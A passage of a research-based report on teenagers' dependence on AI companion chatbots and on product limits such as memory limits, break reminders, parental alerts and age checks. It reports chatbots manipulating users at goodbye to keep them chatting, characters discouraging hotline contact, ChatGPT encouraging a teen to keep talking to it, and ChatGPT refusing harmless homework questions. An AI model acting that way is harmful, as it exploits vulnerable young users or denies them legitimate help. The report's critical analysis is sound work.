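3. **Disclosure.** Nobody seems to be judging her, so she types things she has never told anyone.
4. **A reply that remembers.** The next day the app asks about the swimming lesson she was dreading.
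5. **Return visits.** She comes back every night, and the app becomes the first place she takes a bad mood.
6. **Less practice with people.** She spends less time on the awkward business of making friends, so she still lacks company and the cycle starts again.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence for them differs a great deal:

| Step | Evidence in minors | Evidence in adults |
|---|---|---|
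| Need for company | Distress predicted later dependence on AI in one large study | Mixed |
| Agreeable reply | Teenagers' own accounts | Some experiments found short-term relief |
| Disclosure | Teenagers' own accounts | Heavy users disclosed more a year later |
| Memory | Teenagers' own accounts | Its separate effect is conjecture |
| Return visits | Teenagers' own accounts | Heavy use tends to persist, but several weeks of assigned use did not raise dependence |
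| Less practice with people | Accounts of neglected friends; loss of social skill is conjecture | Heavy users spent less time with people, but the order is unknown |

The second step draws on attachment theory, according to which people become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) applies this to chatbots, which are available at any hour, cost little or nothing, and never seem annoyed by another message. On the fourth step, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* suggests that memory gives the user a sense of shared history, while prompt replies and an apparent personality make the chatbot seem like someone to share it with. To measure memory's effect, researchers would have to compare the same chatbot with and without it.

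### Attachment and the business built on it

Pediatricians have adopted parts of this account. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 *JAMA Pediatrics* Viewpoint by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, describes five kinds of risk: data harvesting, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and manipulation, and dependence through compulsive use.

They argue that children naturally bond with caregivers and peers, and that a chatbot that writes "I understand you" exploits this tendency to keep them engaged. A company can then make money from the bond, for instance by putting a chatbot behind a paywall once a teenager is attached to it. An AI girlfriend or gaming buddy could also learn when a young user is most likely to give in to an advertisement.

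Radesky and colleagues argue that a chatbot's constant availability can foster dependence. A chatbot is always there and supportive, whereas a friend goes to bed, gets bored or has a bad day. Notifications and leaderboards give teenagers, who have weaker impulse control than adults, further reasons to return. The researchers expect the risk of dependence to be highest for young people who are lonely or neurodivergent, have limited social skills, or are deeply interested in fantasy.

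The Viewpoint is a two-page opinion article that calls its framework preliminary and the research limited. It cites a study of adults to support its point about lonely teenagers. It also says that teenagers who avoid vulnerable moments with people "will lose practice" in handling them, but cites no study that measured such a loss. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes a similar concern in a paper in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, which also suggests that immediate, non-judgmental guidance could benefit teenagers' emotional development. A shy teenager who talks to a chatbot every evening might lose practice, or might have spent those evenings alone anyway.

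### Whether distress or dependence comes first

If lonely or unhappy children seek out chatbots, a survey will find that heavy users are unhappier even if chatbots do them no harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study of students who used a companion chatbot, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Suppose one in ten of those lonely users had stopped feeling lonely because of the app. About 81% of users would still be lonely, and a careless comparison with other students would make the app look harmful.

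To find out which comes first, researchers have to question the same people more than once. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, did this with 3,843 Chinese adolescents, whose average age was 13. The adolescents answered questions about depression, anxiety and dependence on AI in the spring and autumn of 2022. The researchers then calculated how well each score predicted the others half a year later, after allowing for where everyone had started:

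| Score in spring | Score in autumn | Standardised effect (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 (not significant) |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 (not significant) |

The first figure means that if two adolescents were equally dependent in spring but one had a depression score one standard deviation higher, that adolescent would score about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence in autumn. Adolescents' motives for using AI accounted for part of this link. Distressed adolescents became slightly more inclined to use AI to escape problems or avoid being alone, and adolescents with those motives later became more dependent. Using AI for entertainment or information did not account for any of the link.

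A cycle would also require dependence to increase distress, and the study found little effect in that direction. Multiplying the two effects for depression gives 0.104 × 0.018, or about 0.002. An extra standard deviation of depression would therefore add, through dependence, only about 0.002 of a standard deviation to depression a year later. The *p*-value of .188 implies that the true effect of dependence on depression could be as large as about 0.045, but even then the product is only 0.005. On these figures, the average adolescent was not in an escalating cycle.

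Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary at present. That was a fair reading of their 2022 data, which are only weak evidence about companion apps in 2026. The questionnaire's definition of AI was broad enough to include Siri and service robots, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. A small group can also get much worse without much change in the average.

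There is hardly any newer evidence of this kind for minors. In a September 2026 review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues call longitudinal studies of depression and anxiety in adolescents "especially limited" and describe only the Chinese one. They think the relationship may run both ways. Other studies of adolescents have measured them only once. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, for example, found that adolescents who reported more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. Abuse could plausibly lead a child to look for a predictable, kind listener, but the researchers did not measure loneliness or why the adolescents used AI.

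Among adults, the relationship found between chatbot use and loneliness depends on how loneliness is measured. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 people in four Western countries for a year. When the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* adds that people who went through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more.

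### What teenagers describe

Teenagers' own descriptions show the cycle in more detail, though only for those who chose to write about it. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI. The posts came from 291 accounts whose users had indicated that they were 13 to 17 years old. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "obsess", "attach" and "quit", so the percentages below describe posts about heavy use. They do not show how common these problems are among teenagers who use the app.

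The researchers sorted the posts by the six components of a widely used model of behavioural addiction:

| Component | Usual meaning | Most common type of post | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Use clashes with other activities or the user's own wishes | Frustration at being unable to stop | 18.9% |
| Salience | The activity dominates thoughts and feelings | Strong attachment to a character | 13.5% |
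| Withdrawal | Stopping causes distress | Anger or sadness about an update | 6.9% |
| Relapse | The user quits and then returns | Going back to the app | 4.7% |
| Tolerance | The user needs more for the same effect | Casual use that became serious | 4.1% |
| Mood modification | The user relies on it to change a mood | Feeling better after chatting | 4.1% |

Some posts fit the model closely. One teenager missed the bot and felt very anxious when offline, but felt bad while chatting because the bots were fake. Another had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to the app. A third had spent 89 hours on it in a week. Other posts fit less well. A teenager who is angry that an update deleted a favourite character may just have lost something they enjoyed, as a viewer does when a series ends. Casual use that grows into a serious hobby isn't tolerance unless the teenager needs more and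 more of it to get the same comfort. One researcher assigned all the final codes after discussing them with colleagues, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have agreed.

The posts also support the first step of the cycle. Writers more often said they had started using the app to cope with distress (12.3%) or loneliness (7.6%) than for creative writing (3.1%) or entertainment (2.5%). But at least 70% of posts gave none of the reasons the researchers recorded, and teenagers who already regret using the app may misremember why they started.

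*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* covers far more posts (3,930, from many forums), but a language model estimated from the text whether each writer was a teenager. One person felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot was not real. Another had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. A third said the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations. The last remark resembles what Radesky and colleagues fear, but it is only one person's impression, and nobody measured whether their expectations had changed.

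Some teenagers in the smaller study cut back on using the chatbot when they noticed the harm, when they returned to friendships or other offline interests, or when restrictions made the app less appealing.

### Longer studies and trials with adults

Most of the evidence about changes over months comes from adults. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship (β = 0.32) and disclosed more to them (β = 0.28). This fits the idea that repeated use deepens a user's bond with a chatbot.

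In one study, people who had disclosed more to chatbots at the start did not use them more intensively later (β = –0.03), though confiding may still make a conversation feel closer. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using chatbots.

The study also offers evidence on the last step, less practice with people. Participants who engaged more with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β between –0.14 and –0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Through this path, a person one standard deviation higher in chatbot engagement would have well-being about 0.02 of a standard deviation lower, which is negligible for an individual.

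Zhang and colleagues interpret the path as displacement, meaning that chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend together. However, they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so the lack of company may have come first. For example, someone whose friends had moved away might have turned to a chatbot to fill empty evenings. The researchers also lost 63% of the original participants, mostly because these people had left the recruitment platform, and could only partly correct for this.

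Trials can address the problem that people choose whether to use a chatbot, because the researchers decide who uses what. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest trial covered here, asked 981 adults with an average age of 40 to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

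An early version of the paper reported several differences between these conditions, including less emotional dependence with voice than with text. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so articles that still cite the voice result rely on a finding the researchers have withdrawn.

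The early version also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), more emotionally dependent (0.10) and less sociable with other people (–0.05), after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so these figures, like survey results, can't show that longer use caused the differences. People may have talked for longer because they were having a lonely month. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether four weeks of chatting is better or worse than none.

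Two smaller experiments did compare chatting with an AI to another activity. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports on 183 people who either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 participants reported nearly the same dependence on chatbots after friendly conversations with an AI (2.66) as after keeping a journal (2.61).

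People can become more attached to a chatbot without becoming more dependent on it. In a 2024 experiment by Chandra and colleagues, 89 adults used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks to discuss topics such as stress and personal struggles. Their attachment grew, but their reported dependence did not measurably rise. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, questioned 114 people from that experiment a year later. Those who had been more motivated to use AI, for any reason, now reported more problematic use. Their purpose in using it explained more of this link than how often they used it, and the purpose linked to problematic use was managing feelings or working through difficulties. Loneliness at the start did not reliably predict later problematic use.

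The link between using AI for emotional reasons and problematic use partly results from how the questionnaire defines problematic use. The scale that Suh and colleagues adapted counts turning to the system to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use, so people who use AI for their feelings score higher almost by definition. Participants also answered the questions about purpose and problems in the same survey, so the results don't show which developed first.

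These trials suggest that a few weeks of ordinary use is unlikely to make the average adult dependent. They provide much less evidence about a lonely 14-year-old who spends three hours a night with a character she chose. Most participants in the ChatGPT trial had never used a companion chatbot, they averaged about five minutes of use a day, and their dependence scores started near the bottom of the scale.

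### Appeals at the moment of leaving

Some companion apps discourage users from ending a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, and more often in longer ones. A goodbye signals to the app that the user is about to leave.

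The researchers then tested six widely used apps, including Character.AI, Replika and Chai. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. Of 1,200 farewells, 37% drew an emotionally manipulative reply. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, five of the six apps sent such replies. Some made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some aroused curiosity by promising a secret or a photograph, and some described physically holding the user back. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

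De Freitas and colleagues tested the appeals in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times, partly because most people do very little after an ordinary goodbye. Some participants stayed because they were curious, and others because they were angry and wanted to object, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The appeals also made people see the app as manipulative and want to stop using it, especially when the wording was needy or coercive.

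The experiments included only adults and measured how many extra minutes they stayed, not whether they became dependent. An adult who replies "Don't tell me what to do" has stayed longer without being attached to the chatbot. Teenagers may react differently, especially if they believe the character will suffer. One of the Reddit posts describes a character that became upset whenever the user said they would be away for a while.

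Companies have a motive for such replies, since most of the apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras. But the audit doesn't show that anyone wrote the appeals on purpose, because training alone can make a chatbot affectionate. The effect on the user is the same either way, and the company can test for it.

### Relief from loneliness

Many people turn to chatbots for comfort because it helps, at least for a while. Suh and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. The experiment that compared friendly AI conversations with journaling found no difference in loneliness, so a chatbot may not relieve an adult's loneliness any more than journaling does.

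Results also conflict on whether the loneliest users benefit most. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among very lonely people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. Both findings are correlations, so neither establishes that chatbots changed users' well-being. The two groups may also have used companions differently, since a lonely person can chat for fun without relying on a companion as their main support.

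The best evidence that chatbots can help teenagers again comes from teenagers' own accounts. One wrote that practising romantic conversations with an AI had given them the confidence to tell a boy they liked him. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person. Others found it easier to describe panic or painful memories through a made-up scene.

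The same app can help a child rehearse conversations with people or replace the practice they would get from having them. The teenager with the crush eventually spoke to him. Someone who rehearses the conversation every night and never has it may be more comfortable but no closer to a friend. When a child has nobody to talk to, a good friend isn't an available alternative to the chatbot, at least that evening. One young user wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction shut them out.

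### Lawsuits over adolescents' deaths

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a child died by suicide. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI and Google. She alleged that chatbots had drawn her son into an intense and sexualised relationship, that he had withdrawn from ordinary life, and that Character.AI had offered children an unsafe product. Character.AI pointed to its safety measures and argued in court that the law protected chatbot output as speech. A judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle it along with other families' cases.

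In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his death. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and given him dangerous information. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

Conversation records can show what a chatbot wrote, whether it referred a child to help, and whether it kept encouraging closeness when the child was in danger, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Distressed adolescents are more likely to become dependent on AI, as the Chinese study found, and a great many teenagers now use chatbots. Some teenagers who die by suicide will therefore have confided in one, even if chatbots don't affect the number of deaths. A single case also can't show that the chatbot made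 no difference. Nagata and colleagues advise similar caution about publicised reports of psychosis in chatbot users.

A settlement does not determine whether a chatbot caused a child's death, and a court ruling would cover only one child and one product. A company need not wait to learn what caused one death, or how chatbots affect teenagers in general, before fixing a dangerous reply. Discouraging a suicidal child from talking to a parent is a serious fault in a chatbot, whatever else contributed to the child's death.

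### When comfort becomes dependence

Researchers don't agree on what counts as dependence. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that some treated "dependence" and "addiction" as the same thing, while others used "dependence" for leaning on AI too much in schoolwork. A headline about teenagers who are "dependent on AI" may therefore describe pupils who can't start an essay without ChatGPT. Most of the questionnaires come from research on smartphones, gaming or the internet, and they draw the line in different places:

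| Questionnaire | Signs it looks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Five questions for Chinese adolescents | Excessive use, failed attempts to cut down, anxiety without AI, harm to studies or relationships | The cut-off is very low |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, as adapted by Suh and colleagues | Preoccupation, lost sleep, hiding use, chatting to relieve anxiety | The adapted version omits distress at losing access |
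| Emotional dependence scale used by Fang and colleagues | Distress at separation, a feeling of needing the chatbot | Adults in the trial scored near the bottom |

Using a low cut-off, Huang and colleagues reported that the share of adolescents with AI dependence rose from 17% to 24% in half a year. Answers ran from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree", and anyone who averaged more than 2 counted as dependent. An adolescent who mildly disagreed with four statements and mildly agreed with one would average 2.2 and count as dependent. The rise is still notable, but the figures don't mean that a quarter of these children needed help.

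Suh and colleagues left two questions out of their measure of problematic use, one about anxiety without access and one about failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in their survey asked about similar things. The measure therefore doesn't capture the distress that is central to emotional dependence, and a high score may reflect a habit rather than emotional attachment.

Suh and colleagues cite critics of these scales who argue that heavy use should not count as a disorder without loss of control, distress and harm to the rest of a person's life. For example, a teenage boy might chat with a fantasy character for an hour after school while his parents are at work, but readily stop when a friend calls. A teenage girl might chat for only 15 minutes at bedtime, but be unable to sleep when the app is down and have stopped confiding in her sister. A limit based on minutes would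 flag the boy, although only the girl shows signs of dependence.

A parent or doctor can learn more by asking what happens when the chatbot isn't available, what the child has given up for it, and whether the child has tried to stop. Radesky and colleagues advise clinicians to ask about chatbots without judgment. When teenagers want AI companionship, they advise helping with the underlying problem, for example by finding an offline group that shares the teenager's interests. Judging teenagers could easily backfire, since some in the Reddit posts were already hiding their use out of shame.

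## Product limits meant to prevent dependence

Parents and doctors usually learn that a child depends on a chatbot only after the dependence has developed. Companies can act earlier by limiting what a chatbot remembers, when it is available, what roles it plays and who may use it. Hardly anyone has tested whether such limits make young people less dependent. Most of the evidence concerns only whether the limits function as the companies say they do.

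Outside testers have looked most closely at ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for ChatGPT accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and receives money from AI companies, including some whose products it reviews. The testers were only posing as teenagers, so the assessment has the same weakness as tests with simulated children.

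### Forgetting between conversations

A chatbot can draw on what the user has typed in the current conversation. A company can also save facts from old conversations, such as the name of a user's dog, and use them in new ones. Limits on memory mostly apply to these saved facts. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can stop ChatGPT from saving conversations to its memory, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. A European proposal would turn this kind of memory off by default for minors.

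Teenagers' accounts suggest that a chatbot with a memory feels like someone who knows them, so limiting what it remembers should weaken the attachment. Nobody has measured by how much, and users can get around the limit. A child who never starts a new conversation may keep much of the same history for weeks, or can paste in a summary of their life every evening. The character also keeps its name, voice and manner when it loses its memory, and the child may be attached mainly to those.

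Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that memory can also protect a child. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday night that she has been thinking about suicide. It gives her a crisis line number and urges her to wake her mother, but she closes the app. On Tuesday she asks for help with a message telling her friends which of her things they can have. A chatbot with access to Monday's conversation has a strong reason to ask whether she is safe. Without that access, it may just improve the wording, because the request could as easily come from someone moving house.

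If the chatbot remembered everything a child told it, it could ask how her quarrel with her sister had ended, which is the kind of familiarity the limit on memory is supposed to remove. A company could instead keep a small safety record, separate from ordinary memory. The record might hold only the date and type of concern, expire after a few weeks, and be used only to prompt the chatbot to check on her. The European proposal leaves room for this because it exempts information necessary for safety.

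The wording of the check matters too. A chatbot can use the record without expressing affection by saying, "Yesterday you mentioned thoughts of suicide. Are you safe right now?" Saying "I've been worrying about you all day" would bring back the closeness that forgetting was meant to reduce.

Such a record would sometimes be wrong. A boy who typed out gloomy song lyrics might get anxious questions for weeks, and a girl who only hinted at her plans might leave no record at all. The company could also leak this information about a child's mental health or use it for something else. These are reasons to keep the record short and well protected, but they don't justify keeping no record of Monday night.

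ChatGPT may already use something like it. In the institute's test, parents received warnings only about accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, so the testers suspected that the system relies on a history of such conversations. If they are right, a child who mentions suicide for the first time gets the least protection.

### Breaks and time limits

ChatGPT for Teens has break reminders, which suggest that the user stop, and time limits, which force the user to stop. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that break reminders appear more often for teenagers than for adults. The reminders also remind users that they are talking to an AI and needn't reply at once. Either a teenager or a parent can set quiet hours, when the chatbot is unavailable.

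The closest evidence on compulsory limits comes from video games. In 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online play on most days. In a 2023 analysis of billions of hours of play, David Zendle and colleagues found no evidence that heavy play became less common afterwards. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children. Chatbots are also easier to replace than a favourite game, since a child can talk about a bad day with any of them.

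A daily limit of two hours, or 14 hours a week, affects only the heaviest users, because most teenagers would never spend that long with a chatbot. The teenager who wrote on Reddit about spending 89 hours on Character.AI in one week would have had to cut that by 84%. Somebody that attached might open another app when locked out, and might need help stopping as well as a time limit.

Quiet hours have a clearer purpose, because a child who can't chat at two in the morning has one less reason to stay awake. But that may also be when a child feels worst, so the screen shown when the chatbot is unavailable should include a crisis line, and the company should test that it does.

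Breaks might help keep a chatbot's safeguards reliable, whether or not they reduce dependence. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* notes that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Starting a new conversation after a break could restore them, but the chatbot would lose whatever the child had disclosed earlier unless the company kept a safety record.

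Product teams have asked child-development experts whether to limit the number of turns in a conversation. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of expert views, leaves the question open, but suggests that companies would need turn limits less if their chatbots had less emotional pull.

### Goodbyes and unprompted messages

A chatbot that pleads with users to stay is easier to fix. When a child says goodbye, it can say goodbye back without asking a question, hinting at a secret or complaining. It can also send no messages between conversations unless the child has asked for a reminder. Adults in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments stayed longer after a chatbot's manipulative farewells, so removing these should reduce at least some unwanted use, but the effect on dependence is unknown.

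Companies can easily check this rule by having a program say goodbye to the chatbot a thousand times and reading the replies. They can apply it without knowing the user's age, because adults don't benefit from a guilt trip either. Messages that mix help with a reason to return are harder to judge. In one exercise that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, a chatbot advises a teenager on a quarrel with a jealous friend and ends with "Tell me what she said next and we'll plan what you send." The offer could help a nervous teenager prepare, but it also brings the chatbot into the friends' conversation.

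### No romance and no best friends

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) bars ChatGPT from using romantic language with under-18s, encouraging them to depend on it emotionally, or suggesting that it is conscious or has feelings. The detailed rules behind the policy also forbid first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't explicit. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, added that the model shouldn't call itself a friend. OpenAI's stated policy is therefore close to the transparent style that most adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment liked less.

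The best evidence for such rules comes from a four-week experiment with adults by Hannah Kirk and colleagues, which Neugnot-Cerioli summarises. Making an AI's replies more relational led to growing signs of attachment, and users came to see the system as more of a companion and more conscious. But attachment is not the same as dependence, and teenagers may respond differently.

ChatGPT follows some of these rules better than others. It refused explicit sexual role-play in the institute's test. But Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an article about the same test, that its replies in conversations about friendship were no better after the launch than before. When a tester wrote "my other friends tell me I talk to you too much", ChatGPT answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It could have asked instead what the friends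 had noticed.

That reply doesn't contain the word "friend", a claim of feeling or any romance, so a simple filter would let it through. A company can easily ban particular words, but a chatbot can take a friend's place without using them. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British survey in which 35% of 9- to 17-year-olds said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or a health condition, the figure was 50%.

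Role limits are even harder to enforce when users create the characters. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls Character.AI characters that were advertised in their descriptions as skilled in suicide prevention but romanticised suicide in role-play. When reporters told one character they wanted human help, it replied as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a hotline. Companies therefore have to test what characters write rather than rely on their descriptions.

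Some teenagers use made-up scenes to practise difficult conversations, and a strict ban on role-play also stops a chatbot from helping them rehearse by playing, for example, a classmate. The chatbot could still suggest opening lines. A looser rule could let it play the classmate briefly and then ask when the teenager plans to have the real conversation.

### Directing children to other people

Some limits direct a child to other people, such as a parent, a teacher, a friend or, in a crisis, a hotline. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, the chatbot more often encouraged testers to talk to a trusted adult. But among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

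OpenAI may have replaced one kind of advice with another. "Talk to an adult you trust" is good advice for a lonely child, but it is not enough for someone in immediate danger and may be useless to a child whose parents are the problem. The best reply would often include both kinds of advice. The comparison can't show that the teen mode itself caused the falls, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model over the same weeks. How much the falls matter also depends on how many prompts the clinicians flagged. With 100 prompts in each round, a fall from 33% to 23% could easily be chance, but with 500 it almost certainly would not be.

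These tests don't show whether teenagers act on a referral. A chatbot could make that easier, for example by helping a boy write the first text to his aunt. It could also do harm by referring him too readily. If it suggests a hotline every time he mentions a bad mood, he may conclude that it doesn't want to listen and keep serious problems to himself.

### What parents can control and see

Once a parent and a teenager have linked their ChatGPT accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, turn off features such as voice and image generation, and receive a notification in certain emergencies. According to OpenAI's help page, parents cannot read the conversations, and either side can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent finds out if the teenager does so. In the Meta AI app, parents see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight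 to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Emergency notifications matter most, but ChatGPT's have repeatedly done badly in tests. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that in a Common Sense Media test in November 2025, the notifications took between 24 and more than 48 hours to arrive after explicit messages about suicide, and sometimes never came.

Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested seven kinds of risk with an account registered to a child. Parents received some alerts about physical harm, pornography and health, but none about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware. The missing alerts may not be a fault, since OpenAI promises alerts only in limited high-risk situations, and few parents want an email every time a child asks about malware. More troublingly, ChatGPT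 refused harmless questions, such as anatomy homework and history questions that quoted slurs, without alerting parents.

The alerts were still unreliable by October 2026. The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour at a time, and received no alerts. A system that caught half of such cases would miss 12 in a row by chance only about once in 4,000 tries, but these misses may all have shared a cause. OpenAI said afterwards that its systems can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, although Fowler reports failures well after that.

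The wider test produced four alerts, all on accounts with a long history of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The headline figure is less informative than the result for new accounts, because not every prompt calls for an alert and one alert can cover a whole conversation.

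More alerts would not always be better. A false alert could needlessly reveal a teenager's private worries to a parent, and teenagers who expect their parents to hear about everything may stop telling the chatbot anything. But a missed alert may be worse than having no alert system, since parents who rely on alerts could take silence to mean that their child is fine.

Children can also undo some settings. Parents can schedule Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to guide pupils through their work. The testers got around Study Hours by deleting the "@study" that ChatGPT had added to their message. When they left it in, a button to show the answer still appeared 43% of the time. Parents also can't link an account they don't know about, which is a problem given how far French parents underestimated their children's use of AI.

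### Working out who is a child

Nearly all these rules apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor. Many services simply ask for a date of birth, which a child can invent. Age assurance tries to improve on this in three main ways:

- **Prediction from behaviour.** OpenAI uses a model that considers the age of the account, the hours of activity, patterns of use, topics of conversation and the age the user has given.
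- **Estimation from a face.** Software guesses the user's age from a selfie.
- **Verification.** The user proves their age with an identity document or another official record.

Character.AI combines its own model with outside services such as Persona, which checks identities, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

Age estimates based on faces are least useful for people close to the age limit, because the software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the most accurate software was off by an average of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photographs, down from 4.3 a decade earlier. A company can let fewer minors through by requiring further proof of age from anyone who looks under 25, but it then has to ask many young adults for their documents.

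Every system that predicts age from behaviour faces the same trade-off. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has one million users who are minors and nine million who are adults, and its model correctly identifies 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults. It would put 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults in teen mode, so a third of the users in that mode would be adults, and it would still miss 100,000 minors. If the company set a stricter threshold to misclassify fewer adults, the model would miss more minors.

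OpenAI's system detected none of the minors in the institute's test. Testers used accounts registered to adults and sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, but ChatGPT never moved the accounts to teen mode. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT referred to that age in a reply but left the accounts in the adult version.

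This doesn't give an error rate for real teenagers, whose accounts are older than the paid testers' and who may be online at different hours. OpenAI may have good reasons not to reclassify an account after one remark, since an adult might be joking or asking on a child's behalf. But the chatbot could immediately become more careful in that conversation while the company decides what to do about the account. Arif and colleagues' tests suggest that a single instruction about the user's age improves replies considerably.

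Supporters of compulsory age checks, such as Koh (2026) in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, argue that safeguards for teenagers do little good if they don't reach teenagers. Opponents such as Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, call age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media and prefer transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents. Yet most of those safeguards and tools also depend on identifying which users are children.

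Privacy is a stronger objection to age checks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* warns that smaller companies might be tempted to use the data from these checks to target advertising. Companies can reduce the need for checks by applying some limits to everybody. Requiring an honest goodbye or banning chatbots from pretending to be human would barely burden adults, so companies can check ages only for rules that would restrict adults unfairly, such as quiet hours or a ban on romantic fiction.

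### Excluding minors altogether

Character.AI went furthest among the large companion services. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the company would end open-ended chats between its characters and under-18s by 25 November. Until then, the company limited minors to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the ban took effect.

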